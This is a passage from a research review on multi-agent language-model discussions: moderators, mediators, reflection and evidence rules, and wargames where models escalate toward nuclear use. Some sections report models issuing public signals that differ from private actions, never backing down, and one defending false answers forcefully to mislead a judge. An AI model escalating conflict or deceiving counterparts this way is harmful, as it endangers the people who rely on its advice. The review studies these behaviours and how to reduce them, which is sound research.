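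One model also played every part in each discussion, including the moderator. Tsirmpas and colleagues chose this for cost and simplicity, and acknowledge that it makes the moderator and the participants dependent on each other. The participants may respond unusually well to advice in their own style, and the moderator may fail to notice a problem it shares with them. The experiment cannot show which effect was more important, because it did not test a different model as moderator.

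The first version of the paper, from February 2025, gives some independent support for the level effect. It used a different set of models and had a language model score toxicity instead of Perspective. Unmoderated discussions were again more toxic than moderated ones. The best moderator's instructions described a game in which it would earn or lose points for particular actions and outcomes, although nobody tallied the points. The prompts based on guidelines for human moderators did no better than a plain list of rules. That version had only 24 discussions per condition, and Tsirmpas and colleagues described most of the differences as fairly small.

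The main drawback of a moderator is the extra text. A moderator that posts after every comment doubles the number of messages, and the program has to run it after every comment even if it posts nothing.

### Moderators that cannot stay silent

The moderators spoke at nearly every opportunity, with all three prompts and throughout the discussion. The one partial exception was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which spoke less often.

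This may be partly because developers train chatbots to answer whatever they receive. When Tsirmpas and colleagues let ordinary participants choose between commenting and staying silent, the six models commented 97.3 per cent of the time on average, and four of them commented every time. Instructions to speak only when necessary mostly failed to overcome that tendency in these experiments.

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, showed ten researchers in computational social science 721 six-comment excerpts from real discussions and asked whether a facilitator should encourage someone, discourage someone or do nothing. The researchers had practised on examples of facilitation but were not professional facilitators. Most of them usually preferred to do nothing. Six language models, given the same guidelines, chose to intervene far more often, especially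 to encourage someone. In 36 cases, the models' majority choice matched none of the researchers' choices. The most extreme of these cases were calm exchanges of stories and opinions, such as one about gender, education and changes in the job market. The models apparently treated a neutral conversation as an opportunity to praise someone.

In a second test from the same study, the models read real discussions led by human facilitators and predicted whether the facilitator would speak next. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model predicted an intervention almost every time. Llama 3.1 70B predicted only about a fifth of the real interventions, although a model of the same name and size had spoken at nearly every opportunity when it moderated the simulated forum. The two tests differ in many ways, but they suggest that a model that seldom recommends intervening may still write an intervention almost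 every time it has the chance. If so, it may help to separate deciding whether to speak from writing the message. A small classifier trained on these discussions was steadier than the language models, although only about 40 per cent of the interventions it predicted happened.

In a regression by Tsirmpas and colleagues, moderated discussions had lower toxicity than unmoderated ones under all three prompts, which suggests that moderation helped. This is better evidence than their suggestion at one point that constant intervention may be a sign of ineffective moderation, which they based on moderators continuing to speak without toxicity coming down. Toxicity barely changed from turn to turn within a moderated discussion, so an observer who saw only those discussions could easily conclude that the moderator was achieving nothing. The steady rate of intervention also doesn't show that the participants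 still needed correcting, since these moderators spoke whether or not there was anything to correct.

It is less clear whether a moderator changes the behaviour of the person who provoked the intervention. Tsirmpas and colleagues looked at cases where a participant commented, the moderator intervened, and the same participant commented again. Trolls scored 0.150 higher than others on the second comment, and participants who had been more toxic before the intervention tended to be more toxic after it. Compared with the minimal prompt, the MIT and Cornell prompts changed the score by only −0.007 and −0.002, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that moderation strategies change the general course of a discussion more than the next comment of the person concerned. But every participant in the analysis had just seen an intervention, so the result shows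 only that detailed guidance was no better than minimal guidance at correcting individuals, not whether any intervention is better than none.

Some transcripts show participants turning against the moderator. In one, the moderator again asked everyone to remain civil, and a participant complained that it kept repeating itself "like a broken record". Two others joined in, and one said that the moderator was silencing them. In another, after the moderator formally warned one participant, a second mocked the warning and urged the first not to back down, and a third asked for fewer threats of warnings and bans. These are selected examples, and average toxicity was still lower in moderated discussions, but they show how a moderator could add to the hostility by giving participants a new opponent. Korre and colleagues cite research finding that unnecessary intervention increased toxicity in human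 forums.

Human groups have complained about model moderators too. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a model sent messages at fixed intervals to groups of people making a decision. The groups appreciated its help in organising information, but found it more distracting than a human facilitator. Its messages were also much longer than the human facilitators' messages.

A more selective moderator has helped human groups make better decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hiring problem that they could solve only by sharing information each member held privately. One copy of GPT-5 scored how helpful an intervention would be, and another wrote a message only if the score passed a threshold. Of the 46 groups without a moderator, 15 unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of the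 46 whose moderator wrote to the whole group and 26 of the 46 whose moderator wrote to individuals privately. No group had a moderator that spoke constantly, so the study cannot show that selectivity caused the improvement. It also did not measure escalation. It is relevant here mainly as a working example of a moderator that decides whether to speak before it writes a message.

### Moderators that take a position

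The experiments above measured the tone of comments. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, measured opinions instead. They placed agents in a network that determined who could read whose posts, and gave each agent an opinion between −1 (completely against) and 1 (completely in favour) on a subject such as remote working. At each step, one agent wrote a short post. Each agent that read it then gave its new opinion as a number, taking into account its old opinion and how stubborn it was supposed to be.

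The study used two scores. Polarization was the variance of all the opinions, so it was high when they were far apart. Extremization was the opinions' average distance from 0, so it was high when they were strong, whether or not the agents agreed.

Some members of the network became moderators. A neutral moderator kept its opinion at 0 and wrote balanced posts. A contrarian moderator added up its neighbours' opinions and took the opposite side, always at full strength. For example, if its three neighbours have opinions of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, the total is 0.2, so the moderator adopts an opinion of −1. Neighbours who are almost neutral then read posts from a committed opponent. The contrarian is, strictly speaking, a critic rather than a moderator, but the study used both types as alternative ways to restrain the conversation.

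The paper says that neutral moderators generally reduced polarization in ordinary networks, but it also says that they did not substantially change the outcome, so the size of their benefit is doubtful. Contrarian moderators helped less and sometimes increased polarization, which is not surprising because they brought extreme opinions into groups that had few.

The results changed when the researchers added manipulators, agents with extreme opinions whose task was to push others towards the extremes. The main setting had six manipulators, whose opinions never changed. Both kinds of moderator then generally reduced polarization, and the contrarian ones usually worked better when the network was highly polarized. A neighbourhood that has already moved far to one side may need a stronger counterweight than a neutral post.

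No type of moderator brought polarization back to where it would have been without manipulators. The formula for gain suggests this is because an agent that never changes its opinion provides a constant push, which a moderator can partly offset but not remove.

The study's scoring method exaggerates some of these effects. The moderators were existing members of the network, and by the paper's definitions both scores include every member. In a network of 100 agents, turning an agent with an opinion of 0.8 into a neutral moderator lowers extremization by 0.008 before it sends any messages. Turning the same agent into a contrarian moderator raises extremization by 0.002. Scores that excluded the moderators would show whether they influenced the other agents.

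The agents also had very little memory, because the instructions for updating an opinion contained only one post and no record of earlier discussion. An agent therefore could not tire of a moderator's repetition the way some participants in the simulated forum did.

### Moderators that seek agreement

A moderator can also try to bring opponents together. *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) compared a neutral moderator with a "consensus builder" that prompted the debaters to find common ground. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, an openly released OpenAI model, held five-round debates on 100 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Both copies had instructions to be contrarian and to try to persuade.

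Reza measured agreement by converting each agent's final statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how similar the two lists were. A score of 1 means the statements were essentially identical by this measure. With the neutral moderator, scores varied widely, and many debates ended between 0.3 and 0.7. With the consensus builder, most scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and fewer debates ended below 0.7.

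The debaters' stated confidence in their arguments was almost the same with either moderator. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two debaters averaged 0.782 and 0.786 with the neutral moderator, and 0.785 and 0.781 with the consensus builder. Reza concludes that the moderator changed the outcome by structuring the conversation, without changing how the agents reasoned. Self-reported confidence is too weak as evidence to establish that, but the scores suggest that a moderator can make opponents' final statements more alike without lowering either debater's stated confidence.

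All of these debates had a moderator, so they cannot show whether the neutral moderator had any effect. Similar final statements also do not prove that the agents agreed, because two statements about the same topic can use much the same language and reach different conclusions. Even if the agents did agree, their agreement could be the empty kind described in the previous section, particularly when the moderator is asking them to agree.

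In a separate experiment, Reza ran 362 shorter debates between two copies of a small Llama model, one playing an analyst and the other an ethicist, all with a neutral moderator. The moderator did not always prevent escalation. In a debate about whether film critics judge films by their ideology more than their quality, a classifier scored the debaters' arguments for social bias. The average score was 0.5 in the first two rounds and 1.0, the maximum, in the third. The similarity between the debaters' positions fell from 0.793 to 0.726, then partly recovered to 0.770. Reza chose this debate because bias rose more in it than in any other, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. In another selected debate, which began from an openly racist claim, the bias score fell from 0.5 to 0 by the second round.

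### Mediators in flame wars

Moderating is hardest when a quarrel has already started. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 Reddit threads containing flame wars, which are long exchanges of hostile messages and personal attacks. They gave twelve models two tasks. The judgment task was to identify unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the argument had escalated. The steering task was to write a message that would calm the participants and return them to the source of their disagreement.

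A model judge scored the answers out of 10 against a list of principles written for each thread. Three language models proposed the principles, a fourth merged them, and people checked the result. Averages ranged only from 7.81 for the smallest Llama model to 8.41 for two Claude models. These scores measure how good the answers looked to the judge, and don't show whether anyone would calm down after reading them.

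To test that, the researchers inserted mediation messages into the threads and had a small language model write the users' next replies. This simulation covered only the six openly released models. Li and colleagues report that mediation made the replies less toxic and reduced the number of exclamation marks, but hardly changed how argumentative the replies were, which they measured by weighing signs of disagreement against signs of politeness.

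The published results compare one mediator with another and give no figures for the original threads, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The toxicity score, which counts negative words, ranged from 25.4 with Qwen3-4B as mediator to 39.9 with Qwen2.5-7B, while the argumentativeness score only ranged from 5.99 to 6.42. The choice of mediator therefore had a large effect on the users' language and very little on how much they disagreed. In Qian's debates, tone instructions also changed how debaters expressed agreement far more than the positions they held. But the people arguing were simulated in both cases, and a real user in the middle of a quarrel might ignore the mediator or attack it.

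Li and colleagues also compared the models' messages with ones that human mediators had written for an earlier dataset. The models' messages were much longer and considerably harder to read. They asked fewer questions and were less likely to address people as "you", which made them sound more neutral but also less engaged. The human messages came from different conversations, which may explain some of these differences. But people disliked the length of the model's messages in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, and in a conversation between agents, longer messages would also give later speakers more text to reread.

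## Asking each participant to reflect before it speaks

A moderator can influence a debate only through messages that the debaters may ignore or react badly to. Developers can also change the debaters' instructions. They can add a reflection instruction, which is a direction to think privately before speaking, for example about the risks of the next move or the best arguments on the other side.

On each turn, the controlling program includes the instruction to reflect in the agent's prompt. The agent writes its private thoughts and then its message or action, and the program passes only the message or action to the other agents. Since a language model continues the text it is given, a paragraph about how a crisis could get out of hand should make a mild action more likely to follow than a severe one. Generating the thoughts takes time and money, but they don't lengthen the shared transcript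 the way a moderator's messages do.

### Considering how the opponent could win

Prasad and Nguyen tried several instructions meant to reduce overconfidence in debates between copies of one model, where each side's true chance of winning is 50 per cent. In the standard version, they told each debater that its opponent was an equally competent copy of itself, yet the average bet still rose by 11 points.

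The variants changed what the debaters read or who could see their bets:

- Exact odds: the prompt added that each debater therefore had exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning.
- Public bets: each debater could see what its opponent had bet.
- Skilled opponent: the debaters read that they faced a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was still a copy.
- Third-person view: the debaters used a published technique called reasoning through perspective transition, which has a model look at a question from another point of view.
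- Opponent's case: the debaters had to think through why they would win, and also explicitly consider why the opponent could.

| Variant | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Exact odds | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Skilled opponent | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 6.7 |
| Third-person view | 71.0 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
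| Opponent's case | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 3.1 |

As the earlier comparison showed, exact odds mainly lowered the overall level of the bets. Considering the opponent's case almost entirely affected how much bets rose during the debate. The opening bet was slightly higher than in the standard debates, but the later rise shrank from 11 points to about 3. Exact odds therefore produced much lower closing bets (57 against 70), while considering the opponent's case was better at limiting the rise.

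The better choice could depend on the length of the debate. If confidence in both groups had kept rising at its average rate, the debaters who knew their odds would have become the more confident group after six or seven more speeches. But their confidence rose by only 1.3 points at the closing speech, so they might never have overtaken the other group. Prasad and Nguyen tried adding a fourth round, but most models had trouble staying coherent and the results were inconclusive. They did not report testing the two instructions together, which would be an obvious next step.

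Results also varied widely among the ten models. Given exact odds, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B opened and closed with confidence of about 50, the correct figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 36 to 54, and Qwen-Max from 43 to 62. Those two models account for half of the average rise, and the other eight rose by an average of 4.4 points. Most of Gemini's rise also brought it closer to 50. The finding that confidence climbs even when a model knows its odds is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

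The instruction to consider the opponent's case gave more consistent results. Confidence rose less than in the standard debates for nine of the ten models. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the rise fell from 17 points to 3, and for GPT-4o-mini it fell from 13 to 1. The exception was DeepSeek's chat model, whose confidence rose by about 7 points either way. Each figure comes from only 12 pairs of bets, so the results for individual models are rough.

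It is not obvious why this instruction worked, because the debaters already had to examine their own weaknesses. The rebuttal format required them to list weak points in their own responses. But the same part of the speech also had to provide additional support and end with the heading "Why We Prevail", and the closing speech had to explain why any lost arguments did not undermine the case. Each debater therefore listed its weaknesses and argued them away before placing its bet. The new instruction may have had more effect because it presented defeat as a real possibility, but this is a guess. A simpler explanation is that any mention of losing hints that the experimenter wants a lower bet.

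According to the results section, the public-bet prompt left out the sentence about exact odds, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes it. If the appendix is right, the sentence did not keep opening bets near 50 once the opponent could see them, and its large effect in the private version would look much less dependable.

All these results are limited mainly because they concern bets, which the debaters placed after writing each speech. Prasad and Nguyen did not report whether the instructions changed the speeches. In most variants the opponent never saw the bet, so reflection could calm the opponent only by changing the speech. The experiment therefore shows that reflection can slow the growth of an agent's private confidence, but not that it lowers the gain between agents.

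Thinking for longer does not have the same effect by itself. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) had two reasoning models debate 10,112 questions about cause and effect. Reasoning models write out a long chain of private reasoning before they answer. One model answered first, and the other looked for flaws in the answer. A model that defended its answer did not become less confident, and a model that changed its mind often became more confident. Some of that confidence was justified, since debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.2 to 89.4 per cent and the other's from 78.0 to 87.5. Vamosi had also instructed the first speaker to be confident. Even so, private reasoning before every reply did not make the models more cautious when they were criticised, so what a model reflects on probably matters more than how much it reflects.

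### Reflection in a wargame

A wargame scores agents on their actions, so it depends less on what they say about themselves. Rivera and colleagues published the standard design in 2024. A single model plays all eight nations, each with its own history and objectives. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chooses from the 27 scored actions, and a language model then updates the description of the world that the nations read the next day. Rivera and colleagues ran the game ten times with each model from each of three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

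The five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now several generations old. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The escalations were sudden and unpredictable. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated the most.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used the neutral start from this game to test simple restraints. Their agents all ran on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model whose developers had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers. They chose it as a hard test because they expected it to escalate quickly and be hard to control.

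They tried three additions to the prompt, each shorter than 50 words:

- Background theory was a summary of research on escalation, which ChatGPT had condensed from a RAND Corporation review. It noted, for example, that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening and may misread new technologies.
- Reflection on planning asked each nation to write up to 250 words of private thoughts about balancing its objectives against the chance of provoking unwanted responses.
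- Reflection on de-escalation asked for private thoughts of the same length about strategies for de-escalation.

They also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The table gives the average escalation score over ten games in each condition.

| Condition | Average score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Background theory | about 5.9 | −8% |
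| Reflection on planning | 4.61 | −28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The small effect of background theory suggests that agents need to apply a warning to their own situation, not just read it. But the theory also differed in content. Much of it was about sending clear signals, which a nation can do while it builds up its forces, and none of it told the nations to hold back.

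The two reflection instructions make a cleaner comparison because they had the same form and word limit. Changing the subject from planning to de-escalation reduced the score from 4.61 to 2.76. Elbaum and Panter report a statistically significant effect only for the de-escalation version. They did not test an order to de-escalate without private thinking, so the agents may have been responding to the hint about what the experimenters wanted. In that case, much of the benefit would come from naming the goal rather than from reflecting.

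Compared with the baseline, reflection on de-escalation reduced the agents' posturing by over 40 per cent and violent escalation by over 80 per cent. Nuclear actions disappeared, but they were already rare in the baseline. The baseline average of 0.08 per nation per game amounts to about six nuclear actions across all ten games, and a single game could have produced most of them. Ten games without a nuclear action are also too few to establish safety. Even if one game in four included a nuclear action in the long run, ten in a row without one would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

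The models still escalated in every condition over the 14 days. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 at baseline, 6.5 with reflection on de-escalation and 6.7 at the lowest temperature. Reflection therefore lowered the score by about 41 per cent on the last day, compared with 57 per cent over the whole game. The gap in points was wider on the last day than on average, so reflection did more than lower the starting level, but its proportional effect had weakened. If intensity grows by multiplication, as in the gain formula, this pattern suggests that reflection delayed some of the escalation, and the baseline and reflection scores might move closer together in a longer game.

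Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether nations achieved their goals, so we don't know what they gave up for this restraint. The score counts only the severity of actions, and a nation that surrendered every objective would score very well. All eight nations also had the same instruction, so the results don't show how a single reflective nation would act among seven ordinary ones. It might stay calm and lose territory, or it might escalate along with the rest.

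The financial cost is easier to estimate. Eight nations writing up to 250 words on each of 14 days produce at most 28,000 words per game. Each nation already reads a prompt of about 1,800 words a day, or roughly 200,000 words per game across all eight, so the added text is modest.

### Why temperature affected escalation

Lowering the temperature worked nearly as well as the best reflection instruction, although it doesn't instruct the model to be peaceful. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Before picking, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the program squares each probability, which favours the more likely words. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most likely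 word.

If, as a simplification, a nation chooses directly between a trade deal and a missile strike, and the strike has a 5 per cent chance at a temperature of 1, that chance falls to about 0.3 per cent at 0.5 and practically zero at 0.01. The worst action scores 60 and the mildest −2, so removing rare severe actions lowers the average considerably. It also makes games more alike. Average scores per nation ranged from about 1 to 12 at a temperature of 1, but only from about 1 to 5 at 0.01.

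By the same arithmetic, lowering the temperature can make escalation more likely. If the strike starts at a probability of 60 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 69 per cent, and a temperature near 0 makes it almost certain. A low temperature makes a model follow its strongest tendency more consistently, whatever it is. It presumably helped in this game because Mistral's most likely actions were usually mild.

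Low temperature also doesn't make different models behave alike. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark in which seven models ran at temperature 0 and still differed widely in how often they escalated. A small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How far one small model can carry the argument

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. They argue that security officials already use the models and will use them more, so warnings against the practice achieve little. In their results, two free changes that need no technical skill roughly halved escalation in a poorly trained model, and they expect better models with more careful prompts to do better still.

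One objection is that ten games per condition with one small model cannot support this conclusion. Elbaum and Panter accept that their findings apply to a single model and need replication, but they think the hard test partly answers the objection. Their reply assumes that models that escalate more are also harder to calm, and the opposite could be true. A model that starts with a high score has more room to improve, and a small model may follow the wording of its latest prompt more closely than a large model with more stable behavior.

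The conclusion also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Halving an average is a substantial improvement in a planning exercise where people check every suggestion. It matters much less if the danger lies in one rare decision, and the experiment was too small to measure rare decisions well.

Evidence from more models suggests that the differences between them are too large to ignore. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 76 escalation scenarios. The models had to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, and most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most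 often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

The benchmark also tested the effect of adding sentences that, unlike a reflection instruction, pushed the models towards escalation. They described the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. Models probably also differ in how they respond to a push away from escalation.

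Even a single model often answered inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Because these were single questions, the results do not show how a crisis develops from turn to turn, but they do show that researchers who compare only a few runs can easily mistake random variation for the effect of an instruction.

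### Newer models that reflect and still escalate

The best recent test of newer models in whole crises is less encouraging about reflection. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once.

Both leaders chose their moves at the same time, without seeing what the other was about to do. Before every move, a model had to go through three stages:

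1. It reflected on the situation, its own abilities, and the opponent's intentions and credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action and gave its confidence in the forecast.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

The models could choose actions ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. None ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when each side found the other's threats credible.

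Payne did not run the same games without reflection, so the tournament cannot show whether reflection made the models more or less aggressive. It does show that models can escalate severely even when they are required to think privately first. One likely reason is that Payne directed this thinking towards understanding and predicting an opponent, whereas Elbaum and Panter's most successful instruction directed it towards de-escalation. In one published example, a model reasoned that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Reflection of that kind could easily help an agent escalate more skilfully.

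Every game also ended in a victory, 86 per cent of them by knockout, so a leader that backed down risked losing. Elbaum and Panter's nations faced no comparable penalty in the score. A reflection instruction that works when restraint carries no penalty may fail when restraint could lead to defeat.

Time pressure had a large effect. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models, but it won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Claude won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. The requirement to reflect was the same in both kinds of game. Each pairing played only a few games, and the scenarios differed in other ways, but a developer who tested a restraint only in open-ended games could badly misjudge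 how the same model would behave under a deadline.

### An instruction with opposite effects in two languages

Prompts that ask for good behaviour can also have different effects in different languages. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that a safety instruction improved a group's score in English but worsened it in Japanese, a reversal Fukui calls "alignment backfire". "Iatrogenesis" is the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

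The instruction told agents to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations, protect vulnerable people, and keep reasoning ethically under social pressure. It did not ask them to think privately, but the experiment is relevant because both this instruction and a reflection instruction work only through the participants' own prompts.

In the first study, ten agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played people living in a residential facility under an authority figure. They spoke for 15 rounds while scripted events became more coercive, from social friction to sexual pressure, punishment of those who resisted, and enforced silence. None, two, five, eight or all ten of the agents received the safety instruction, which was always in English. The conversations were in English or Japanese, and each combination of language and number of instructed agents was run 15 times, for 150 runs in total.

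Fukui combined three measures into an index of "collective pathology":

index = internal monologue + sexual content − protective speech

Each term in the index measures how far a run was from the average, in standard deviations. The program identified internal monologue by brackets or asterisks around a passage, and the other two by keyword lists. In English, the average index was 1.27 when no agents had the instruction and fell to −1.22 when all ten had it, a very large effect (1.84 standard deviations). In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00, an effect of 0.77 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.92, so the true effect could be close to zero.

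Fukui's explanation is that the safety instruction made Japanese-speaking agents talk more about protection without challenging anyone. In Japanese, about 89 per cent of protective speech appealed to group harmony, in phrases such as "let's all protect each other", whether or not any agents had the instruction. In English, the figure was 41 per cent, and agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change of procedure.

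Much of the apparent harm may come from the index itself, which counts private thinking as a symptom. With the safety instruction, agents in Japanese produced more protective speech, which lowers the index, so the rise must have come from internal monologue or sexual keywords. In a larger follow-up, internal monologue alone explained the difference between languages in which the index fell and those in which it did not. An instruction that made agents write down their doubts before speaking could therefore count as harmful even if they then behaved better. A keyword count may also treat an agent that names and condemns a sexual demand as producing sexual content.

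When the authority figure enforced silence, however, Japanese-speaking agents refused more often with the safety instruction. If none of them had it, 52 per cent refused, compared with 74 per cent if all of them had it. When the script introduced forced intimacy, 74 per cent of instructed agents refused in Japanese and 37 per cent in English. Fukui points out that the Japanese refusals were collective appeals and did not confront the person responsible. That is a fair criticism of their quality, but it does not clearly show that a group that refuses more often has become worse.

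The follow-up covered 16 languages and 1,174 runs, again with Llama. The index fell in eight languages, including English, Russian and Turkish. It did not fall in the other eight, and the largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French. Together, those eight languages showed no statistically significant rise, so the evidence that reflection failed to help in them is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Another language model translated the materials, and no native speakers checked the translations.

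A third study tried to correct the problem in Japanese with a further instruction asking agents to address individuals by name and consider what each person needed. The agents used names much more often, but about 86 per cent of their protective speech still appealed to group harmony, and the index did not improve. One agent, for example, addressed "Yuki-san" and then proposed that everyone protect each other together. Agents can evidently follow the wording of an instruction and miss its purpose. The same could happen with private reflection if an agent writes a thoughtful paragraph about de-escalation and then sends the message it would have sent anyway.

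The last study tested two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. In English, the index fell for both, although the change for Qwen was not statistically significant. In Japanese, neither model showed a reversal, so the reversal may be specific to Llama. However, the safety instruction did not reliably increase protective speech in either model, so it is unclear what the comparison tested.

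The paper also describes its first study inconsistently. The abstract calls all four studies preregistered, meaning that the researcher publicly recorded the hypotheses before collecting the data, but the methods section says that the first was exploratory and that nobody had predicted the reversal. The methods section also describes a way of standardising the scores that would make the average zero in every condition, so Fukui cannot have obtained the published figures that way.

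Other work suggests that Japanese does not generally make models more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Developers can't predict the direction of the effect from either result, so those who write a reflection instruction in English for agents that speak another language would have to test it in that language with the model they intend to use.

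## Requiring evidence in every turn

An evidence rule requires each message to cite a source, quote the exact claim it is answering, or show the result of a check. Unlike a reflection instruction, which acts on an agent's private thoughts, it applies to the message itself. A model can always use stronger wording than its partner but can't always produce stronger evidence, so the rule should reduce how much intensity passes from one turn to the next.

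A model sometimes wins a debate by being forceful, without any evidence. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave one agent the correct answer to a question and told it to explain the answer neutrally. They gave a second agent a false answer and told it to defend that answer forcefully and admit no doubt. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for example, the forceful agent insisted that their unique immune system prevents it. A third agent read both answers and picked one. The five fairly small open models that served as this judge sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. Most of them made the fewest confident mistakes when the answers were 90 to 120 words long. Each debater spoke only once and had no documents to search, so the experiment shows the problem but doesn't test whether requiring evidence would solve it.

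### Asking, checking and blocking

A developer can ask for evidence in the prompt, have the program check and label the evidence, or have the program block any turn that lacks it. These methods would handle this invented exchange differently. Two agents are discussing a council's trial closure of Mill Street to cars, and both can read the council's report. According to the report, shop takings fell by 4 per cent and injuries fell from nine to five. One agent calls the trial a triumph. The other replies that it "destroyed local trade" and attributes the phrase to the report, which doesn't contain it.

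- Asking: the prompt tells both agents to support their claims from the report, and nothing else happens. The first agent has no sign that the quotation is false, and answers that the trial saved countless lives.
- Checking: the program searches the report, fails to find the phrase and marks it as unverified. The first agent sees the mark and can reply that takings fell by only 4 per cent, although it can also ignore the mark and answer in kind.
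- Blocking: the program returns the reply to its author with the reason. The author tries again with "takings fell by 4 per cent", and the program passes this version on. The first agent never reads the invented phrase.

Only blocking keeps the heated phrase out of the transcript, so in theory it should lower the gain more than the other two versions.

Checking quotations has been common in debates between language models since 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and showed the result in later rounds. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adapted this system and told the judge not to trust any unverified quotation.

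Checking for an exact match takes little compute and leaves no room for dispute, but it proves only that the words occur in the source. If the council's report contained the sentence "few residents believe the closure destroyed local trade", an agent could quote only "the closure destroyed local trade", which would pass the check and reverse the meaning. An agent could also accurately quote that takings "fell by 4 per cent", then add in its own words that this was a catastrophe from which the street will never recover.

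More demanding checks test whether the evidence supports the claim. In *SMADE-IE* (2026), agents argue about how to classify a name in a text, such as whether "Amazon" is an organisation. A separate scoring model rates how strongly the text supports each answer, and the program filters out weak answers before the debate begins. Under the prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater lists two to four tests that could settle the question and states whether each side passes them. All these designs are meant to produce accurate answers, and any calming effect would be a by-product.

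### When the prompt only asks for evidence

Prasad and Nguyen were studying confidence, but they asked for evidence in every debate they ran. In the opening speech, a debater had to label the support for each claim as either evidence or principle and explain how it led to the claim. In the rebuttal, it had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering. The judging criteria favoured specific, verifiable evidence and included whether a side had left arguments unanswered.

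The debaters' confidence still rose in all four main set-ups, so the requirement was not enough to stop the rise. It may have slowed the rise, but every debate used this format, so there is no comparison group without it.

The format left several ways for confidence to grow. A debater could label its support a principle and avoid offering any facts, and nothing in the method checked a citation before the opponent read it. The debaters also bet on whether they would win, and a debater that has just listed labelled reasons for its own side has given itself more text from which to predict a win. The quotation rule probably made it harder to misrepresent an opponent, but it also copied the opponent's wording into the next speech. In a hostile debate, that could increase escalation by repeating the phrases that caused offence.

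A rule requiring evidence can also apply to changes of position, which might help prevent empty agreement. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Al Juboori, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had three models diagnose plant diseases from 1,219 photographs of leaves. Each model first answered alone, then took part in two rounds of debate. A model that changed its diagnosis had to name the peer that had influenced it and a new visual feature that supported the change. The system flagged changes that cited no such feature, but it did not check whether a cited feature was in the photograph.

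The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, benefited most, with its share of fully correct diagnoses rising from 18.3 to 30.4 per cent. The group's weighted vote hardly improved, going from 35.9 to 36.0 per cent. Al Juboori and colleagues conclude that influence was unrelated to accuracy, but the two appear related in their counts for this group. The models named GPT-4.1 as the influence 899 times, Grok 446 times and Qwen 155 times, which is also the order of their accuracy.

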